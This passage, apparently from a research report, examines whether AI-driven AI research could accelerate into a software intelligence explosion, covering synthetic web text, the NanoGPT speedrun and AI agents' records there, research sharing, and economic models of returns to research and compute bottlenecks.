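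They have several ways to protect themselves. Archives from before ChatGPT still exist, so new AI pages can't displace the old human ones. AI text is also less common where quality tends to be higher. Visokay and colleagues found it on 12 percent of pages from the most widely linked sites, compared with 28 percent from the least linked, and on only about 6 percent of .edu and .gov pages. Models have also kept improving quickly while the AI share of the web rose, which is evidence against a severe effect so far, though better training methods could easily hide a mild one.

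The harm is more likely to appear in what models learn about recent events and ideas. Text from before 2022 doesn't cover those, and finding newer human writing means relying on detectors that make mistakes. Filtering therefore takes more work as the share of AI-generated text grows, even if it prevents model collapse.

Learning from users avoids some of these problems, since each correction brings in information from outside the model. But it may become slower as agents improve. Cursor currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while Jackson and colleagues expect users of future agents to check in only every few hours or less often. Those users should give clearer feedback, because they will be judging a finished job, but they will give less of it. Chan and colleagues add that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for AI systems that are better than they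 are. Learning from people has brought models a long way toward human ability, but it will probably do less to take them beyond it.

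## Do open sharing and social media speed up AI research?

Besides supplying training text, the internet spreads research ideas between groups. This probably speeds up AI research a good deal, because people can build on each other's results instead of rediscovering them. The case for social media is weaker. Posts seem to bring a paper more readers and citations, but that doesn't necessarily mean they help produce more knowledge.

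Sharing also counteracts the tendency of research to get harder. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can accelerate even as each improvement requires more work, if enough people work in parallel and reuse one another's methods.

### How an advance travels

Researchers often first share a new method in a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review. Many release their code too, and some release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Posts on X or Reddit draw attention to the work. Other groups try to reproduce the results, which exposes methods that worked only for their inventors, and some groups improve the method. Once a method is in a standard software library, people can use it without reading the paper.

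Muon spread less formally. It is an optimiser, the rule that decides how to adjust a model's parameters during training, and it evens out each adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate. In October 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan used it to set a record in a public training contest, on a model small enough for hobbyists, and he explained it in a blog post that December. In February 2025 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a version that worked on larger models, along with code and a trained model. In July 2025, about nine months after Jordan's record, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with Muon and one of the largest open-weight models. *Aster* (2026), which introduced an AI research system of the same name, calls Muon the most notable advance to come out of the contest.

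### The NanoGPT speedrun

Jordan started the contest, called the NanoGPT speedrun, in May 2024. Participants train a small model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The clock stops when the model's average prediction error on unseen web text (its validation loss) falls to 3.28. A model would have about the same loss if it always gave equal probability to 27 possible next tokens, one of them correct, because e^3.28 is about 27.

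| Date | Record time | Speed relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | 1 |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes | 15 |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 |
| June 2026 | 79.7 seconds | 34 |
| Before 28 October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 68 |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | About 400 |

Brunborg's *N-gram hinted language modeling* (2026) lists every record since January 2025. Most of the changes cut the time by less than 2 percent, but the gains compound, so 69 changes of 1 percent each would halve it.

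Each record comes with its code, so the next participant can build on it. One participant added a table with extra information about pairs of neighbouring tokens, which cut the training time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds. Others moved part of this work to the GPUs and reduced the data the chips had to exchange for it. A later record used a table of token sequences with 84.6 million rows. Participants also simplify each other's work. One replaced an elaborate set of connections within the model with a single saved value, which made training 0.8 percent faster.

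*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a post from October 2025, gives rough estimates of how much time each recent change saved. New ideas about the model and its training account for about 19 seconds of the savings, and better engineering for about 9. Many of these improvements appeared only in the shared code, not in papers, so citation counts would miss them.

The latest record, by Brunborg, cut the time by 83 percent, slightly more than all the other records since January 2025 combined. Brunborg used the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a lookup table of which tokens follow each short sequence in the training text. The model gets the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

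It is also a good reason not to treat the record as a measure of AI progress in general. Web text is full of repeated phrases and quotations, which a lookup table predicts very well. On some rare passages, such as lines from *Moby-Dick*, the hints reduce the loss from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2, so the model is almost reciting them. Most of the gain comes from ordinary phrases, but it is unclear how much of that gain would remain in a large model that already predicts those phrases well.

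The contest can't show exactly how much sharing contributed, because nobody ran a version without sharing for comparison. But participants made a long series of small gains, many by adjusting someone else's idea, and this would have been hard if everyone had worked alone. Others have copied the format. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a similar contest for models that work with tables of data, where shared improvements cut training time from 74 minutes to 55 seconds.

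### What AI agents have added

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave AI agents the code for one of the contest's records and asked them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled across the 19 tasks, even with detailed hints about what had changed.

AI systems have since set records too. Aster improved the record by 1.6 percent, mainly by making the GPU code load data more efficiently. According to its paper, two earlier systems, Hiverge and Locus, had improved it by 1.3 and 0.9 percent. Wang (2026) reported on X in June that an automated system from the company Recursive had cut the time from 79.7 to 77.3 seconds, or 3 percent. These gains are ordinary for the contest, and they don't show how many attempts failed first or how much people guided the agents.

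A separate track of the contest keeps the model and data fixed and scores entries by how few training steps they need, so participants can improve little besides the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. They reached 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for people, largely by combining and tuning methods that people had published. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents couldn't improve on the baseline.

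The Claude agent found one of its main ingredients, a new variant called Contra-Muon, only because it had stopped and needed a restart, after which it checked the shared code. Neither agent reliably looked for new contributions while running, a weakness that is easy to fix.

In a later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the agents had no internet access. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps, while the best human entry took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82 percent of the gap. Agents may still need shared work, because the models had learned from published research during training and all the winning ingredients resembled known methods. But the result suggests that a strong agent can rebuild much of what a community has found without seeing the latest code.

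*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used the contest to train an AI agent that proposes code changes for a separate model to implement. The agent's programs reached a lower loss in the same time when it was trained with the study's new method than with ordinary reinforcement learning. People's shared work on a contest can therefore help train AI systems that may later do such work.

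### What a post does for a paper

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two people, known on X as AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, who post new AI papers to large audiences. For each paper the pair had shared, the researchers looked for a similar one the pair had not shared. The papers had to come from the same venue and year and match closely on topic, number of authors and how often other researchers had cited those authors.

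Papers that AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12. The shared papers were also 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half of the sample and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth.

The two might simply be good at spotting papers that other researchers will cite. To allow for this, Weissburg and colleagues used peer-review scores as a check on quality. With invented numbers, suppose 60 percent of shared papers and 41 percent of the others are highly cited, while 54 and 50 percent have high review scores. The adjusted effect is

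(60 − 41) − (54 − 50) = 15 percentage points

In the real data this adjustment also made the effect smaller, but it remained statistically significant.

The adjustment works only if review scores capture the other reasons people cite a paper. An exciting topic or a well-known company can attract citations without impressing reviewers, which would leave the adjusted estimate too large. But half the papers appeared on X within a day of release, so some reviewers may have seen the posts, which could make the estimate too small.

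Weissburg and colleagues also cite randomised trials in other fields that found no significant effect of tweets on citations. Those trials avoid the selection problem, but they didn't test accounts with as large a following among AI researchers as AK and Komatsuzaki have. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that scientists with more followers tend to tweet higher-impact papers, which fits the idea that popular accounts partly choose papers that would have been cited more anyway. AK and Komatsuzaki probably do raise citations, but by less than the raw medians suggest.

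Even if posts about papers do increase citations, they may not speed up research. If a post leads people to cite one paper instead of an equally good one, the field gains nothing. It benefits when researchers find a useful method sooner, or notice one they would otherwise have missed, and the study didn't measure either. The speedrun is better evidence of progress because even a popular idea has to make training faster to count.

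### When a whole field amplifies its own progress

Sharing could also matter for the larger feedback loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models several organisations that use AI in research and learn from one another. For each pair, the model compares two quantities: how much an improvement at organisation j raises later research productivity at organisation i (g_ij), and how quickly further progress gets harder for i (σ_i). Their ratio is

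K_ij = g_ij / σ_i

When i and j are the same organisation, the ratio describes its internal loop. An organisation on its own amplifies small improvements only if K_ii is above 1. The whole field does so if

ρ(K) > 1

Here K is the table of all these ratios, and ρ(K), its spectral radius, is the factor by which each round of research eventually multiplies a small gain. The field amplifies its own progress when organisations' internal gains, combined with the gains they pass to one another, outweigh the rising difficulty of research. This can happen even if every K_ii is below 1.

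Suppose two laboratories each keep 0.7 of an improvement's effect from one round to the next and pass 0.4 to the other. Without sharing, a gain of 1 in one laboratory would shrink to 0.7 and then 0.49. With sharing, it becomes 0.7 in that laboratory and 0.4 in the other, for a total of 1.1, and after another round the total is 1.21. Sharing makes improvements grow across the field, even though they would shrink in either laboratory alone.

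For two laboratories that are each below 1, the condition comes down to

K_12 × K_21 > (1 − K_11) × (1 − K_22)

In the example, 0.16 is greater than 0.09. If one laboratory uses the other's ideas but shares nothing, the left side is zero and the joint loop can't amplify itself, however much that laboratory benefits. Ideas have to travel in both directions or, in a larger field, eventually return to the laboratory they came from.

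Burtsev also compares imaginary futures. In one, closed laboratories have strong internal loops and exchange little. In another, each organisation is below 1 on its own, but they all share freely. Progress from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems takes 6.1 years in the closed field and 2.8 years in the open one, despite 20 percent less research effort in the open field. Burtsev chose all the values for illustration, so the results aren't forecasts and show only that strong sharing could make up for less effort.

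Nobody has measured K for the real AI industry. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a related condition and find from a rough calculation that the feedback loops are getting stronger but can't yet sustain an acceleration.

### Attention draws talent and money

Public success can help researchers find jobs and collaborators. Jordan, for example, joined OpenAI soon after publishing Muon. Public success can also attract investment, which pays for staff and chips. But the information that gets attention isn't always the most important.

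In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. Markets hardly reacted. In January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and its chatbot rose to the top of Apple's download chart. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, wiping out almost $600 billion of market value in a day. The cost figure had already been public for a month, and many posts didn't mention that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

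More usefully, within days the same attention had also led researchers to start trying to reproduce R1's methods in public, including at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

Research effort can be misdirected in a similar way. Weissburg and colleagues warn that if researchers rely on a few people to choose what they read, those people's interests may crowd out other topics. Contests can also misdirect effort, since a trick that speeds up a tiny model may be useless for a large one.

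### Secrecy, imitation and too many papers

Leading developers now publish much less about how they build their models. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, training data or computing power, citing competition and safety. Anthropic also gave competition as its reason for redacting METR's findings. Secrecy protects a developer's lead, but several companies may pay for the same research as a result.

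Open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and the lag may differ in other fields. The lag also doesn't show how long a secret takes to leak, because a developer can catch up by inventing a similar method itself.

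Another way to catch up is distillation, or training one model on another's output. In March 2023, Stanford researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples, then used them to train a small model, Alpaca, to follow instructions. The whole process cost less than $600. But later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained this way copied ChatGPT's style much better than its factual accuracy.

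Distillation spreads abilities that a developer has kept secret, but it also gives developers a reason to reveal less. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

Openness has a drawback when papers become very easy to write. In October 2026 arXiv, the main preprint site for AI research, limited submissions because of a surge in papers. AI conferences were already accepting thousands of papers when Weissburg and colleagues did their study, and as the number of papers grows, researchers depend more on others to tell them what to read.

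## When would the feedback loop run away, and when would it fade?

A fully automated loop runs away if AI adds research capacity faster than research gets harder, and fades if it doesn't. Most published estimates put AI research slightly on the runaway side, but nearly all of them are uncertain enough to allow either outcome. They also come from simple models, which are more useful for working out what a runaway loop would require than for predicting whether one will happen.

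### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Most analyses adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth across whole economies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how researchers apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, usually its efficiency, and R the amount of research. A then increases at the rate

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

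where δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, which is the percentage by which software improves in a given time:

g = δ × R^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as much research makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers repeat some of one another's work and spend time coordinating.

The exponent β (beta) represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.8 and software becomes twice as good, the same amount of research improves it at only 57 percent of the earlier rate. Developers can make some easy gains only once, such as removing duplicated web pages from the training data (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*).

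With these two values and a fixed staff, each doubling of A would take 1.74 times as long as the one before. To keep a steady pace, a company would need about 2.5 times as much research for every doubling.

### When AI does all the research

Under full automation, the amount of research depends on the software. If AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. Putting this into the growth equation gives

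g = c × A^(λ − β)

where c is another constant. Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

r = λ / β > 1

This is the r that stands for the returns to research effort. The table shows three cases with λ at 0.6.

| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, in units of the first | Result |
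|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.15 | 20.2 | The loop fades |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.00 | 10 | Growth stays steady |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 5.8 | Growth accelerates |

Even in the first case, software keeps improving, roughly as the fifth power of time, but by a smaller percentage each year.

The third case leads somewhere impossible. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. The first ten doublings take 5.8 years, the next ten about a year and a half, and the ten after that about four months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into

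1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7 years

With the unrounded ratio, the model reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must break down before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity, and treats the date as a sign that something the model leaves out has to take over first.

The equation leaves out the time each round of the loop takes, so every improvement helps with the next one immediately. If a better system always needed at least a week to produce its successor, there could be at most 52 rounds in a year, and 52 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if the length of the rounds shrinks toward zero quickly enough.

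Growth could be extremely fast without ever becoming infinite. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. Progress would be accelerating, but if the pattern continued, the system's capability would still be finite on every future date. Early evidence of acceleration therefore wouldn't show that the most extreme version of the model was right.

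### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r from past growth. While software improves at a steady percentage rate, R^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, which means that

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research input

If efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used the number of published papers to measure research input in three fields. For language models, it also tried a measure based on OpenAI's compute spending and staff since late 2022. Spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency grew about threefold. Weighting compute by two thirds and staff by one third gives an r of about 0.96.

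Tadepalli collects several earlier estimates and adds a new one. The earlier estimates include those in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's *Estimating idea production* (2024).

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Training efficiency against number of papers |
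| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Same |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Same |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 0.96 | None | Training efficiency against OpenAI's staff and compute spending |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Training efficiency against research input |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Progress of chess programs against research input |
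| Eth and Davidson | Several | None | 1 to 4 | Doubling times of efficiency against growth in research input |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Computing power needed for a fixed result against growth in staff |

Most of the central estimates are above 1. Only one of the statistical ranges lies entirely above it, the one for language models based on papers, and the central estimate for the same field falls by half when OpenAI's staff and spending replace the papers. Evidently the choice of measure matters about as much as anything the researchers learned about AI. (If the number of chips for experiments stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill would cut all of their estimates by two thirds, to below 1.)

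Paper counts are a poor measure of research input because ideas cross between fields. Language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to work in computer vision. A count of language-processing papers leaves that work out, and counting only the work at OpenAI leaves out academic research. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would make research input grow more slowly and raise r.

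The data on progress are no better. For these AI fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software improvement and had to assume it was constant, although reasoning models may have raised it. Chess has better data because programs have played rated games for decades. It is also the only field with a central estimate clearly below 1, which is a slight reason to doubt the higher estimates for other fields, though chess programs are very different from language models.

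### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 percent as long as the last. They started from an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. The growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the time needed is

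4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else holds research back.

The result also depends on λ and β separately, not just on their ratio, r. A λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, which hardly fits the idea that researchers duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, and hope the data give a better estimate of the ratio than of either exponent. If λ were 0.6 and r were unchanged, reaching ten times the pace would take about 37 months, more than twice as long.

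On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the jump in research capacity that full automation would bring at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that an AI system needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That would amount to 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's models. Leading companies, by comparison, employ thousands of people. Even with λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research would make progress about 60 times as fast if nothing else were in short supply. The estimate of a year and a half therefore illustrates how the loop compounds, but it could be far too long or far too short.

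### When some tasks still need people

All of this assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks limit the whole process, as in Amdahl's law. How much they limit it depends on whether more work by AI can make up for less work by people. For example, a team that can't think of better experiments might compensate by running many more mediocre ones.

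Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, research needs every task in fixed proportions, and extra work on one can't make up for a shortage of another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a value from an economic model of automation by Epoch AI. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has unlimited computing power, the most research that L people can support is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

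The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the same people could do without AI.

| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5.9 |
| 20% | 5 | 62 |
| 10% | 10 | 366 |
| 1% | 100 | About 134,000 |

The last 10 percent of tasks could therefore be a severe obstacle or a fairly minor one. Nobody has measured σ between AI and human work in AI research. Tadepalli's value rests on studies of how businesses replace workers with machines, which may be a poor guide to how well AI can replace people in designing experiments.

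A hard task also limits progress only until AI learns to do it. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Davidson and others that covers hardware and software research. In it, automation can cause an explosion even if some tasks always remain for people, as long as automation advances quickly enough. But there are hardly any data on which tasks will stay difficult.

### Two conditions instead of one

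Tadepalli objects to the standard model because it measures research as a single quantity. That would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's own model therefore divides AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

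An explosion needs both. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers, and enough chips to run AI that does as much work as 9,000 more.

Suppose first that only efficiency improves, and AI never learns to do more than 80 percent of the tasks. The same chips eventually do the work of a million researchers, then a billion. But with σ at 0.61, the company's research can never exceed that of 62,000 people, because its 1,000 researchers still have to do the other 20 percent. Each doubling of A also requires more research than the last, so growth fades.

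Now suppose that only capability improves. AI learns to do 90 percent of the tasks, then 99 percent, but the chips still supply only 9,000 researchers' worth of work. The company has to spread this work over more tasks. Its total can't exceed

L + X = 1,000 + 9,000 = 10,000

where X is the work the chips can do, measured in researchers. Research has a fixed limit here too, while further improvements keep getting harder, so growth fades again.

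In both cases something stays fixed while the difficulty rises. To overcome this, technology has to keep raising both limits. Tadepalli gives each its own version of r:

- Efficiency returns are the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.
- Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles.

Both values must be above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress accelerates in the long run. In this model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so an explosion depends on how fast AI takes over tasks, not on whether it takes over all of them.

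### Where 1.07 and 3.45 come from

Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, while research staff at leading companies grows by a factor of almost 2.4. The ratio of the two exponential growth rates is 1.07, so each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed for the feedback loop to run away.

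Capability is harder to measure because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days, and credits software with 46 percent of that growth. Tadepalli then works out how much of researchers' time goes into long tasks, and estimates that every doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that AI couldn't do before. Together, these estimates imply that each doubling of research shrinks the human-only share of tasks by a factor of 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold. Since 2^3.45 is about 11, the capability returns are 3.45.

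That looks well above 1, but the evidence behind it is thin. The estimate of how much time goes into long tasks rests on only 15 METR tasks that took people more than four hours, and METR's tasks are tidier than most research. If Tadepalli had included all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon would automate only 30 percent of the remaining work, and the capability returns would be about 1.4. They would also be about 1.4 if research needed every task in fixed proportions. With both changes, they would be about 0.5 and the loop would fade.

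### Why 49 percent isn't a probability

To allow for this uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with different random values for the six inputs. The returns for capability and efficiency were both above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Only the capability return was above 1 in another 37 percent, only the efficiency return was in 7 percent, and neither was in the remaining 7 percent.

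The 49 percent is not the chance of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges for the inputs to cover the published evidence, and wider or narrower ranges could give a different percentage from the same model. The inputs also describe the past, and they cover different periods. The data on staff growth are mostly from late 2022 onward, while the main data on efficiency run from April 2024 to November 2025. The model also leaves out experiment compute, although two versions of the analysis in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) differ on how much of an obstacle it is.

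Tadepalli counts any acceleration that sustains itself as an "explosion", however slow it is. At his central estimate, returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent. Progress would need about 47 doublings to become ten times as fast, and would very likely hit a physical limit long before that. Few people would call this an explosion. The calculation by Chan and colleagues gives a much more dramatic result mainly because it uses higher returns.

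A more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than the other five inputs combined. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of simulations in the fastest fifth.

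The published rates differ widely. Tadepalli combined four of them, giving half the weight to a study that inferred efficiency from the prices of open-weight models. Using that study alone would put the efficiency returns at about 1.4. Using only another of the four, which counts just the improvements that work equally well at any scale, would put them at 0.1.

### Past progress had growing computing power behind it

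That low figure points to a general problem with the estimates of r. The study behind it found a total efficiency gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 from the methods it examined. Nearly all of this came from methods that help more as models get larger. Improvements that didn't depend on scale contributed only about 2.6-fold.

Some methods, such as the transformer, save little computing power in a small model and a great deal in a large one. As companies trained larger models each year, these methods saved more without anyone improving them, and the estimates include those extra savings as research progress. In a software intelligence explosion the stock of chips stays fixed, so Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the estimates from past data. It needn't be as low as 0.1, though, because AI researchers could discover new methods that work well at today's very large scale.

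Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates count only gains in pretraining and leave out gains from later training and better scaffolds. Nobody knows whether the errors cancel out.

Full automation would also increase research far more than anything in the past has. Jones wrote his equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for one result before they can plan the next experiment. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which the current level of software limits how much extra researchers can add. This version is more realistic but harder to estimate from the available data.

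### Are better researchers worth more than extra ones?

The threshold of 1 also depends on how software quality translates into research. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher, and the proportional rule holds exactly. But most of the estimates in the table measure training efficiency, and more efficient training gives a company a smarter model instead of more copies. The standard calculation assumes that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth twice as many researchers.

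Suppose instead that research grows as A^c. The loop then accelerates if

r > 1 / c

If twice the effective compute is worth only 1.4 times as many researchers, c is about 0.5 and r has to be above 2, so none of the central estimates in the table would pass. If it is worth 2.8 times as many, c is about 1.5 and r only has to be above 0.67, so all of them would pass, even the one for chess.

There are reasons to expect either outcome. A brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could, which suggests a high c. But intelligence may have grown much more slowly than effective compute, in which case part of the measured progress did little to make models better researchers.

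Tadepalli's model only partly deals with this. In the model, efficiency can't make up for tasks that AI can't do, but within a task, better work and more efficient work still count as the same thing. An AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient. Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste, which some other forecasts rely on.

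### Returns can change along the way

The models usually keep λ and β constant, but a loop could start on one side of the threshold and end on the other. Burtsev explores this with an imaginary research paradigm, such as a family of AI designs, that can improve only up to a fixed limit. Research gets harder as the field approaches the limit. In Burtsev's main example, the feedback from AI has to exceed

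2 / (1 − x)

for the loop to amplify itself, where x is the fraction of the distance already covered. The requirement is 2 at the start, 4 halfway and 10 at 80 percent. A loop with a constant feedback strength of 5 would therefore run away at first and begin to fade once x passed 60 percent. A new paradigm could move the limit and start another runaway phase.

In this model, hiring people or buying chips speeds up progress but doesn't change whether the loop amplifies itself. A loop can also cross the threshold before anyone notices progress accelerating, because the effect is tiny at first. So the doubled pace at Anthropic is weak evidence about r.

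### How much room is there to improve?

Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so the practical question is how much progress would come first. With their values for λ and β, software has to become about 370 times better before progress is ten times as fast. With λ at 0.6 and the same r, it has to become almost a million times better. A ceiling at a thousandfold improvement would therefore allow the tenfold speedup in the first case but not in the second.

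Nobody knows how far AI could improve before it reaches a limit. Ord lists several limits that AI could reach well before those of intelligence itself. The best possible neural network might be far worse than some other design, the best silicon chips are probably far from the best that physics allows, and AI might lack training data for skills that people never write down. An AI system might also start out with weaknesses that keep it from reaching even these limits.

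Ord thinks it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would accelerate as AI took over from people and shortened each round of the loop. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a constant percentage rate, much higher than today's, and finally it would level off. The model with r above 1 would describe only the first phase, but that phase alone could make AI far more capable.

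## Do computing power, time and money limit the loop?

Limits on computing power, time and money all slow the feedback loop, but it is unclear whether any of them would stop it from accelerating. The biggest uncertainty is how much computing power experiments need. If AI researchers can learn what they need from small tests, a fixed stock of chips may not hold them back much until late in the process. If their tests have to grow with frontier models, a shortage of chips could prevent a software intelligence explosion even with r above 1. AI could still help design, build and pay for more chips, but that takes years.

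### Why researchers need chips

A researcher with an idea for a better optimiser can't work out on paper how much it would help a large model. The usual test is to train two models that differ only in the optimiser, then repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether the advantage holds as models grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that experiments took up about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs 10 percent. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar.

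AI systems that do research need chips to run on and chips for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, running more agents leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

### Ten times the labour, the same chips

Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labour and no more chips for experiments. If labour and experiment compute are perfect complements, like drivers and taxis, the scarcer one determines how much research gets done:

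research = min(10, 1) = 1

The extra labour achieves nothing. If each input has an exponent of one half, as in Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, the result is

research = √10 × √1 ≈ 3.2

For the cases in between, the elasticity of substitution, σ, here measures how well labour can replace computing power. With labour L and experiment compute E both set to 1 today, and equal weights on each, the formula is

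research = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The table shows how many times faster software would improve, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
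| 1 (exponents of one half) | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Sceptics of a software explosion cite estimates of σ from other industries. One study of American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, which would cap progress at about six times today's speed, however many AI researchers a company had. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that economists' estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, implying caps between 2 and 100 times today's speed.

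The note argues that these estimates are weak evidence about AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding more workers, while automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

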